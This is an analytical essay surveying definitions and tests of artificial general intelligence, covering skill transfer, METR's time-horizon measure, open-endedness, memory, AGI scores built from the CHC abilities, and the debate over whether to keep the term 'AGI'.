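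Yin and colleagues were therefore less likely to see spurious gains, and they also checked for them. Training on mathematics raised the model's mathematics score to 79.8%, mostly by reducing reasoning errors. Its score on a programming test rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training contained almost no programming. Its score on graduate-level science did not change.

They trained another copy on ordinary conversation, with a second model scoring its replies by what people tend to prefer. This copy was never given a correct answer to a mathematics problem, yet it scored 79.2% in mathematics. It also won 61.2% of comparisons with a reference model in a test of open-ended conversation, against 29.9% for the copy trained on mathematics and 4.3% for the untrained model. If training on conversation improves mathematics as much as training on mathematics does, the training is probably making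 the model use abilities it already had. These experiments would then be weaker evidence than they appear about whether learning one skill creates another.

The training method also matters. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a larger Qwen model on mathematics alone, either with reinforcement learning or by having it imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. Both methods greatly improved its mathematics. On tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation, its average score rose from 45.7% to 53.2% with reinforcement learning but fell to 21.1% with imitation of long solutions. On other reasoning tasks, reinforcement learning raised the average from 30% to about 51%, but two thirds of that gain came from one planning test on which the model had scored only 10.7% before this training.

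Learning one skill can also damage another. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%, about what guessing would give. Training in the opposite order gave a science score of 40.8%.

These results don't fit a purely deep explanation, since logic and conversation improved far more with direct training than without it. They don't fit a purely contingent one either, because the improvement in programming is hard to explain if the skills are independent. But all three studies used small models, and a larger model with broader training might transfer skills differently.

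### Autonomy and the time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, developed the best-known measure of how long a task an AI can complete by itself. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them, and gives the same tasks to models. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

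P(success) = σ(β(log₂ H − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, H is the horizon, β is the steepness of the curve, and σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, as before. When t equals H, the model succeeds half the time. Greater reliability requires much shorter tasks. If a model has a horizon of 10 hours and β is 0.6, it will succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks that take a human up to about 2 hours.

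In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated that the best models at the time had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Progress then sped up. Since May 2026, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks, and some that depend on judgement, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's earlier plot had shown horizons doubling every four months, and growth on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential.

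The name is misleading, because a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI works. METR explains that models usually finish several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. So the switchboard could run day and night for a year and still have a time horizon of one hour. The chemistry system's weeks of work would count as one long task only if later steps depended on what it found in earlier ones.

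The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for machines. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which is a large spread in terms of the generality metric. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

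The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference in speed between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

A larger doubt is that horizons on tidy tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. METR times people who are new to a project, and most of its tasks have answers that a program can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those that companies found in their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The exact ratios mean little because the extrapolations are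 not METR's own measurements, but OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

Models' weaker judgement seems to explain some of this gap. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, but its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But they are improving at such work. METR rated the newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

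### Open-endedness

A system could work alone for years and only repeat itself. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable for some observer. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products. The sequence is novel if, for any t and any later T, there is a still later product T′ that is harder to predict:

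L(t, T′) > L(t, T)

It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence always helps, so that for any t′ between t and T,

L(t′, T) < L(t, T)

A television showing random static is not novel, because the observer soon learns that it is static and has nothing more to discover. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it may stay surprising, but it is not learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether something is novel and learnable also depends on the observer. An engineering student could learn from aircraft designs that a mouse could not understand and that would contain nothing new for a sufficiently advanced alien.

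The definition counts some dull systems as open-ended. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin forever and reports the running total of heads minus tails. The best prediction of any future total is the current one, and the expected squared error equals the number of tosses remaining until then. Later totals are always harder to predict, and seeing more tosses always improves the prediction of a given total, so the machine is open-ended. Hughes and colleagues could reply that observers choose which errors matter to them, and that nobody cares about this total. But then whether a system counts as open-ended depends largely on the observer's interests, when the two conditions were supposed to settle it.

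Open-endedness is independent of breadth. Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaGo open-ended because during training it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and could teach them something, but it did so only in Go. AdA, an agent trained on up to 25 billion variants of tasks in a simulated world, produced new abilities for about a month before the novelty began to run out. Large language models in 2024 were broad but not open-ended, because they learned from a fixed collection of text, and an observer who had learned everything in it would eventually stop being surprised by their output.

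That argument applies to a model on its own. Hughes and colleagues allowed that a model might become open-ended if it kept building on its earlier output and something outside it checked the results. AI companies now have something like this in their own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of one such company. Its main finding, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

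Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The estimate also describes people and models working together. If models are still weak at deciding which tests are worth building, people may be supplying much of the judgement about what is new and interesting. In that case, the open-ended system would be the company rather than the model.

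### Whether a general system has to keep learning

A model with fixed weights is the hardest of the four cases to classify. The blog post *Continual Learning* argues that such a model cannot be an AGI, because storing experiences is different from learning from them. A household robot that records which plants it watered has a memory, but it learns only if months of watering make it a better gardener. The post describes text supplied during a session and searchable databases as workarounds, and notes that current models score about zero on storing long-term memories under a definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues.

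Dhar and colleagues' definition leads to the opposite conclusion. If generality is performance across tasks, a model that already does everything well doesn't need to learn. This is hard to accept for tasks that depend on knowledge nobody has written down. An employee in their third year knows which customers exaggerate and which parts of the software break. METR compares models with newcomers, who lack this knowledge, so even a very long time horizon is weak evidence that a model could replace such an employee.

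However, a system can learn without changing the model's weights. If it keeps good notes, consults them and does its job better each month, it has learned in every way that matters to an employer. GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept its reasoning from one move to the next, which shows how much a system can gain this way within a task, though not that the approach works over years. Developers can also retrain a model on its experience, but new learning may then destroy old, as happened to the science scores in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

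*Continual Learning* adds that nobody can forecast when AGI will arrive, because an ability stuck at zero has no trend to extrapolate. But the ability is at zero only if we dismiss notes and databases as workarounds. A test of how much a system improves over six months in the same job would count any method that worked, and it could show a trend. It would also distinguish the accountant from the model that has stopped learning, which a test of current skills cannot do.

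## Tests and definitions of AGI applied to current systems

In September 2026, two of the best-known people in the AI industry said that AGI had arrived, without defining it. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think it might be about this model" and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He was vaguer before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said the decisive model might be the previous one, Astra or the next, but "somewhere in there, I think we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold".

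Three days after Astra's launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia makes the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and it invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang had also said that "AGI has already been achieved" in March, more than five months before Astra came out, so by his account AGI did not require Astra (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*).

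In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, is sceptical and says he is confident that people will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Walsh assumes that an AGI must match every human cognitive ability, so one such failure is enough to refute the claim. Astra could fail in many such ways and still meet Brockman's standard, "most people's threshold". The two could therefore agree about everything Astra does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

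### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The best direct evidence for current systems comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025). The benchmark measures how often judges rate AI agents' work on real freelance projects at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

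By this measure, the model Brockman and Huang had in mind falls short on about four projects in five. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so its figure for Astra calls for some caution, but even if Astra matched Fable 5.2, it would succeed on fewer than half of the projects. The index is also more lenient than the charter, since it counts a tie with the professional as a success and includes no physical work. Freelance projects may not be typical of all work, but the evidence is fairly strong that no current system meets the charter's definition. This could soon change, given the rise of 39 percentage points in 13 months.

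Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects that the charter's definition contains a value judgement. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. Machines could also stop meeting the definition because the work they do became cheaper, even if they could still do all of it. Suppose they outperform people at 60% of all work, measured by what customers pay for it. Competition between AI companies then cuts the price of that work to a quarter of what it was, while other prices stay the same. The machines' share falls to 15/(15 + 40), or 27%, and they no longer meet the definition. Fixing the list of jobs and prices at some date would solve this problem, but the charter doesn't do so.

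### Levels of performance

DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" sets a lower bar, requiring a "Competent" AGI only to match the median skilled adult on most tasks, whether or not anyone would pay for them. Current systems clearly exceed the lowest level, "Emerging", on many tasks. Whether they have reached "Competent" depends on which tasks are counted, which the paper doesn't specify.

Astra would pass if the list consisted of exam questions and mathematics problems, but freelance projects are harder for it. A median worker would equal or beat a randomly chosen professional about half the time, so Fable 5.2, at 41.3%, is slightly below "Competent" on that kind of work, and Astra is well below. This conversion is rough because the professionals whose work the judges saw may not have been typical, and an average can combine excellent results on some kinds of project with useless ones on others. In *Do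 we already have AGI?*, Todd says AI systems are weaker than human experts at some especially important skills, such as novel research and leading a company. Even if so, they could still count as "Competent", since "most tasks" allows exceptions.

### An AGI score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AGI to have at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score systems on a fixed list of ten broad abilities from CHC theory, the standard hierarchy of human abilities, with 10 points for each. A system needs all 100 points to be an AGI.

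| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

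Each ability has several parts. In retrieval, for example, GPT-5 got four of the six points for producing ideas and words fluently, and none of the four for avoiding hallucinations. In the storage tests, a system has to remember a person it met yesterday, the plot of a film from last weekend, or a new format for a balance sheet. Neither model could do this to any appreciable degree.

GPT-5's scores illustrate a jagged profile. It got full marks in mathematics, where many educated adults would struggle, but none for remembering a shopping list until the next day.

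The human standard is less clear than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested ability, which is more than a college degree implies. A graduate who has forgotten calculus or can't keep a beat would lose points. A deaf person would lose most of the marks for auditory processing, though nobody would doubt that person's general intelligence. A system could therefore fail the test while being as versatile as most of the adults it is supposed to match. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier attempts to measure AGI, including this test, for lacking robust comparisons with people.

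### How to combine the scores

The total of 57% is an arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores, as fractions of full marks, and takes the tenth root:

(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) = 0

A zero on any one ability makes one of the two means zero, however high the other scores are. If GPT-5 had scored 57% on every ability, both means would have been 57%, so the gap between them comes entirely from the unevenness of its scores.

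Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean flatters uneven systems, because abilities depend on one another and the weakest can hold back the rest. Both means belong to a family with an adjustable exponent p:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ)/10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and the formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Lower values of p give low scores more weight, until only the lowest score counts. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

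These figures look more precise than they are. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number and reports a mean of 16% for GPT-5. With the scores above and a replacement of one millionth of full marks, the result is about 15%. (Fourati starts from a total of 58%, which probably explains the difference.) With one hundredth of full marks, it would be 39%. The choice of replacement therefore more than doubles the result, even though no memory test could distinguish a score of one millionth of full marks from zero. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, because the two tests have no common scale and the match would have disappeared if the puzzles had been slightly easier.

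The weight given to each ability matters less. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to favour breadth, but accept that other choices would be reasonable. Doubling the weight of knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics would raise GPT-5's score to 66%, while doubling the weight of memory storage instead would lower it to 52%.

These choices affect how far away AGI seems, but not whether a system counts as an AGI. As long as every ability has some weight, only a system with full marks on every ability scores 100%, whichever weights and mean are used. If GPT-5 gained three points for memory storage and nothing else changed, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would rise from zero to 54%. A score of 57% therefore does not mean that GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile, since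 a system with 90% overall but no memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia.

### Whether notes count as memory

In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would surely score higher. Todd expects GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, inside a harness that lets it act as an agent.

There is disagreement about whether long inputs and searchable databases count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call them "capability contortions", which use a system's strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. They consider these methods inefficient and brittle, and expect them to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Brockman, by contrast, told Stratechery that whether a system stores memories in its weights or in a scratchpad is one of the "details", and that scratchpads had turned out to go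 "unreasonably far".

Brockman has the stronger argument, at least under a definition that consists of tasks. As with learning on the job, the system only has to do the task, and a longer test would show if its notes become useless after a month. Contortions are also hard to exclude consistently. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering uses its skill with text to make up for weaker reasoning, and the graders let GPT-5 run in a mode that sometimes does this.

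### Human abilities as parts of a machine

Psychologists found the CHC abilities by studying how people differ, a method that misses any ability nearly everyone has. Almost every adult can tell their own words from those of the person they are talking to, so tests for people don't need to measure this ability, but a machine might lack it. A machine could therefore get a perfect score on human tests and still have a serious weakness that they don't detect.

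The divisions between abilities may also be wrong for machines. Ilić and Gignac analysed language models' scores and found that they did not separate along CHC lines. Burnell and colleagues, who also start from research on people, think it likely that some aspects of human cognition won't be relevant to artificial systems, and that these systems will have processes that people lack.

This is not a serious problem if the ten abilities are only a checklist, since it is reasonable to test whether a machine has the breadth of a person by listing what people can do, however the machine does it. It is a bigger problem for claims about bottlenecks. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and Fourati uses findings about people to argue that weak working memory limits reasoning. But GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics with only four points out of ten for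 working memory. Its missing long-term memory may well limit what it can do in a job, but researchers have to establish that separately with evidence about jobs, because the human correlations don't prove it.

### Ten faculties and a human sample

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind published a framework in March 2026 that also has ten parts, but a different set. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The framework leaves out speed because it depends partly on hardware, though the researchers want testers to measure it separately. Under the earlier framework, speed accounted for seven of the 43 points GPT-5 missed.

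The evaluation has three stages. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using questions it has never seen. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties can match almost anyone in the sample.

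Few people are likely to be above the median on everything. If scores followed bell curves and every two faculties correlated at 0.5, which is about the usual figure for human tests, only one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten. With no correlation, it would be one in 1,024. A system above the median on all ten would have more even abilities than most people.

Nobody can yet say whether Astra does. The profiles in the paper are hypothetical. For learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, Burnell and colleagues found the existing tests so inadequate that they offered $200,000 in prizes for better ones. The framework would also treat notes differently than the AGI score does, because the framework measures what a system accomplishes, including with its built-in tools. A system that uses notes could therefore get no points for memory under the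 AGI score but beat the median person under the framework.

### The ten tasks and the AGI Society's comparison

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus referred instead to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had chosen for a bet about what AI could do by the end of 2027. They include following the plot of a new film, learning an unfamiliar video game, writing long programs without bugs, and turning mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Three others are writing a Pulitzer-quality book, writing an Oscar-quality screenplay and making a Nobel-quality discovery. Marcus and Brundage would treat success at eight of the ten as strong evidence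 of generality.

Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and adds that Marcus had earlier helped write the definition with the ten CHC abilities. The first objection is right if the tasks are a minimum standard. Almost every human being would fail, because someone who can't write a prize-winning book, write a prize-winning screenplay or make a Nobel-quality discovery can pass at most seven tasks. But Marcus and Brundage offered eight successes as evidence for generality, so a system with fewer could still be general.

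On 10 September the AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra with these tasks and with many older proposals. Its paper, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), begins by noting that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or standard of evidence, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Some of the tests require a body. In Steve Wozniak's, for example, a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation.

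Astra's scores on modern benchmarks varied widely. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software. It scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions in many subjects, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages reflect the difficulty of each benchmark as well as Astra's ability, so the differences alone don't show that its abilities are uneven. An expert in one subject might score far below 57% on an exam that covers many. Human scores on the same questions would be needed to show where Astra is relatively weak.

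The AGI Society also warns against crediting one model with what several can do. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the comparison appeared. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model had generated the proof, and Astra had then converted it into a form a computer could check. Converting proofs into this form is one of Marcus and Brundage's tasks, so Astra can be credited with that step, but any credit for the discovery belongs to the other model.

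### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies each definition to the best public systems of late 2026. The first row is Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 claim that AGI had already arrived.

| Definition | Verdict | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Met | Breadth is enough, even at a modest level |
| Levels of AGI, "Emerging" | Met | Performance can be well below the human median |
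| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | Undecided | Which tasks are on the list |
| OpenAI's charter | Not met | Systems must outperform people at most paid work |
| Ten CHC abilities | Not met by GPT-5, undecided for newer models | Full marks on everything, and whether notes count as memory |
| DeepMind's ten faculties | Undecided | Missing tests and a missing human sample |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Undecided | Some tasks require work that very few people can do |

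The charter and the two definitions at the top of the table require different levels of performance, since a system can attempt nearly any office task and still do most of them worse than a professional. The charter and the test of ten CHC abilities measure different things. A system with no lasting memory could satisfy the charter if most paid work could be divided into short projects, but it would fail the CHC test. A system with the abilities of one well-educated adult would score 100% on the CHC test but might not outperform specialists at their own jobs.

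More data would settle some undecided cases. Researchers could already give Astra or Fable 5.2 the tests of the ten CHC abilities, once with notes and once without, and publish both profiles. Applying DeepMind's framework would require better tests and a few thousand volunteers. But no experiment can determine which tasks belong on the list for a "Competent" AGI, because that is a decision about what the term should mean.

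## Whether to keep the term AGI

If people can partly choose what AGI means, they can also choose to stop using the term. Togelius (2025) recommends this in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, although he wrote a book called *Artificial General Intelligence*. He thinks AGI can't be defined and will probably never be a useful concept. Others would keep the term as a rough direction for research, and some think AGI already exists.

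### Reasons to drop it

The simplest complaint about the term "AGI" is that people use it to mean different things. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that DeepMind's levels, the CHC score and Chollet's learning efficiency measure three different quantities. The term's familiarity hides this. In the jasmi.news essay *agi (disambiguation)*, Jasmine Sun notes that news articles tend to spell out the acronym, insert a short definition between dashes and move on. Fortune (2025) did much the same when it reported that OpenAI had defined AGI as AI that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. But OpenAI's charter doesn't limit the work to cognitive tasks, and it requires machines to outperform people, not just match them.

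Having different definitions of AGI would do little harm if machines were going to meet them all at about the same time. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, says this once seemed possible because AI might have progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimp to a person. The jagged profile of AI's abilities makes it unlikely. Suppose machines reach human level in one ability in 2024, a second in 2026 and a third in 2040. They would meet a definition that requires most of these abilities in 2026, but one that requires all of them only 14 years later. Writers can avoid confusion by saying which definition they mean, although most headlines are too short to include it.

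Another complaint is that definitions of AGI present value judgements as technical decisions. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) compares intelligence to health and well-being, which also depend on judgements about what is desirable, and criticises Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence for leaving such judgements unexamined. The comparison with health is apt, but it supports stating the values openly rather than dropping the term, since doctors disagree about what counts as healthy and still find the word useful. The paper accepts that a scheme like DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" could make those values explicit if society used it to set standards for particular risks, as it does with levels of driving automation.

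They are more worried about what happens when a whole field pursues AGI. They recall that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems, which rely on hand-written rules. They fear a similar mistake now, with most computing power going to one approach. A vague goal also leads to poor engineering. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, but a product that is supposed to do everything has no standard conditions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find that even "generality" has at least eight meanings in machine learning, from the variety of tasks a system can do to how much its performance surprises people.

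Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they can't rule out defining AGI better and keeping it as a goal. But they think that any single goal conflicts with pursuing many specific ones, and that the word encourages hype however carefully researchers define it. They make a good case for a variety of goals, but it is less clear that the word is to blame for the lack of variety. Companies would probably still build very large general models if nobody said "AGI", because customers pay for them, and researchers also chase high scores on narrow benchmarks that have nothing to do with AGI.

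Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no threshold of ability has distinctive consequences. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, since everyone could tell when the Manhattan Project had succeeded and the effects were immediate. They argue that nobody will be able to identify the moment when AGI arrives, and that its economic effects will depend on products, training, laws and habits that take decades to change. They also distinguish ability from power. A system might know enough to do a medical researcher's job but be unable to do it unless people allow it to run experiments on patients. They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

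This argument works well against AGI as a single milestone, but less well against milestones in general. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that AI systems might one day improve themselves without limit, with sudden effects, and they want early warning of this. They are right that definitions of AGI don't track this ability, which could arrive long before or after AGI. METR's estimate that AI has helped to roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic makes this exception more important than it seemed in 2025. A threshold can also be useful without being sharp. Todd concedes that any line is arbitrary, but considers the human level a natural place to draw one.

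The last complaint is commercial. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the computer scientist Ben Recht said that continuing to focus on claims of imminent AGI could obscure what AI is doing to society now. Narayanan and Kapoor note that companies have strong incentives to declare that some system qualifies as AGI, because they have promised it within a few years. A flexible definition makes this easy. According to R&D World, when Jensen Huang said in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved, his example was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

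Dropping the term "AGI" wouldn't remove the incentives, and marketing departments would soon adopt whatever term replaced it. One reader of Toner's essay already sees this happening to "superintelligence". A more promising remedy is to stop companies from judging their own claims. Aguilera Briones compares a definition written by an AI company to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which people would rightly distrust even if its technical content were sound.

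### Essentially contested concepts

Some disputes about words never end, even among well-informed people. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called such words *essentially contested concepts*. "Democracy" is a standard example. Calling a country democratic both describes and praises it, so people who value different things, such as elections, equality or public participation, each have a reason to define the word their own way.

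Aguilera Briones finds that "intelligence" and "general intelligence" have several of the features Gallie described. Both terms express approval, both combine several elements that people can rank differently, and new cases can change how people use them. The term "AGI" has the same three features. Being first to build it would be a triumph for a company, its elements include breadth, level and learning, and people dropped physical tasks from common definitions when robots lagged behind.

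Gallie also required the rivals to recognise that others dispute their use of the word. Marcus and Huang clearly recognise this, but someone who reads a news article that gives only one definition of AGI may not know that the term is disputed.

The hardest condition to meet is that all sides accept a common example from which the concept derives. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets it. Human beings are the obvious candidate, and most definitions refer to them. But LeCun denies that human intelligence is general, so at least one prominent participant rejects the example. AGI therefore resembles an essentially contested concept but may not be one.

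People would also lose less by giving up the word "AGI" than by giving up "democracy". Someone who believes that their country is a democracy won't be satisfied with "democratic in sense 2", but a researcher who studies learning efficiency can say "learning efficiency" instead of "AGI" and lose nothing. The people who need the term are mostly those who want to announce that they have built AGI or deny that a rival has.

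The comparison does explain why better models haven't ended the argument. If people disagree about which achievements matter, more achievements won't settle the disagreement. Aguilera Briones concludes that institutions should pay more attention to who may set, check and revise a definition. Permanent disagreement can also benefit a concept. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite an argument that disputes about "privacy" help the concept adapt to new technology.

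### Vague terms that still guide

In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compared AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone driving there from far away needs only the general direction, and the exact borders matter only once they are close. An earlier blog post, *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It’s Near*, makes the same point using a holiday in New York. Friends who live far away can easily agree to buy plane tickets, but as the trip approaches they have to decide whether they meant the state or the city, and then which theatre and which seats.

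This is the best case for the term, and it fits the history. In the early 2000s, programs could read postcodes or detect credit card fraud, but each did only one thing. "AGI" referred to something very unlike these programs, and it hardly mattered that Goertzel's group and Gubrud had defined it differently. Toner agrees that the term was useful then. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, and thinks the term stopped being useful once AI systems began to match some of those ideas, perhaps as early as ChatGPT's release in 2022. The comparison therefore supports past use of the term better than current use.

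The blog post goes further and treats the disagreement as evidence that AGI is near. A reader replied that people also disagree heavily about what the Second Coming will look like, which doesn't show that it is near. The reply is fair if the disagreement is about definitions, since Legg and Hutter had already collected about 70 definitions of intelligence in 2007. But disagreement about whether a particular system qualifies as AGI is newer and more informative, since nobody seriously argued over whether Deep Blue did.

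Even this shows only that current systems meet some definitions. A driver who has reached San Jose is in the Bay Area but is still about 50 miles from San Francisco. If the definitions differ enough in difficulty, a system can meet the easiest one many years before any system meets the hardest.

### The claim that AGI is already here

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 Noema essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, compares language models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable and had little memory, but people could program it with loops and conditional instructions, which earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer lacked. Its successors improved on everything except its generality. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect later AI systems to improve on today's models in the same way.

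The comparison holds only if intelligence has a threshold like the one for computers. A universal computer can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory. Nobody has found an equivalent property of minds. In the discussion below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts that Turing, who discovered universality in computation, would have applied the idea to intelligence. Easwaran adds that intelligence also seems to involve speed, whereas a universal machine is usually much slower than the machine it imitates.

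In a February 2026 comment in Nature, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks instead compared language models with people. They argue that individual people have general intelligence even though nobody can do everything, and that we recognise it from what people say and do, without looking inside their heads. They say language models now show similar breadth and skill, and so have general intelligence by the same standard.

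Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, where the research took place, describes three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert work such as solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues held that models had reached the first two, and that the third can't be a requirement because very few people reach it.

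At the first level, they could point to an experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. This is odd evidence of human-like intelligence, because the figures should have been about equal if the judges couldn't tell the difference. They probably relied on superficial cues that the model displayed more strongly than people did.

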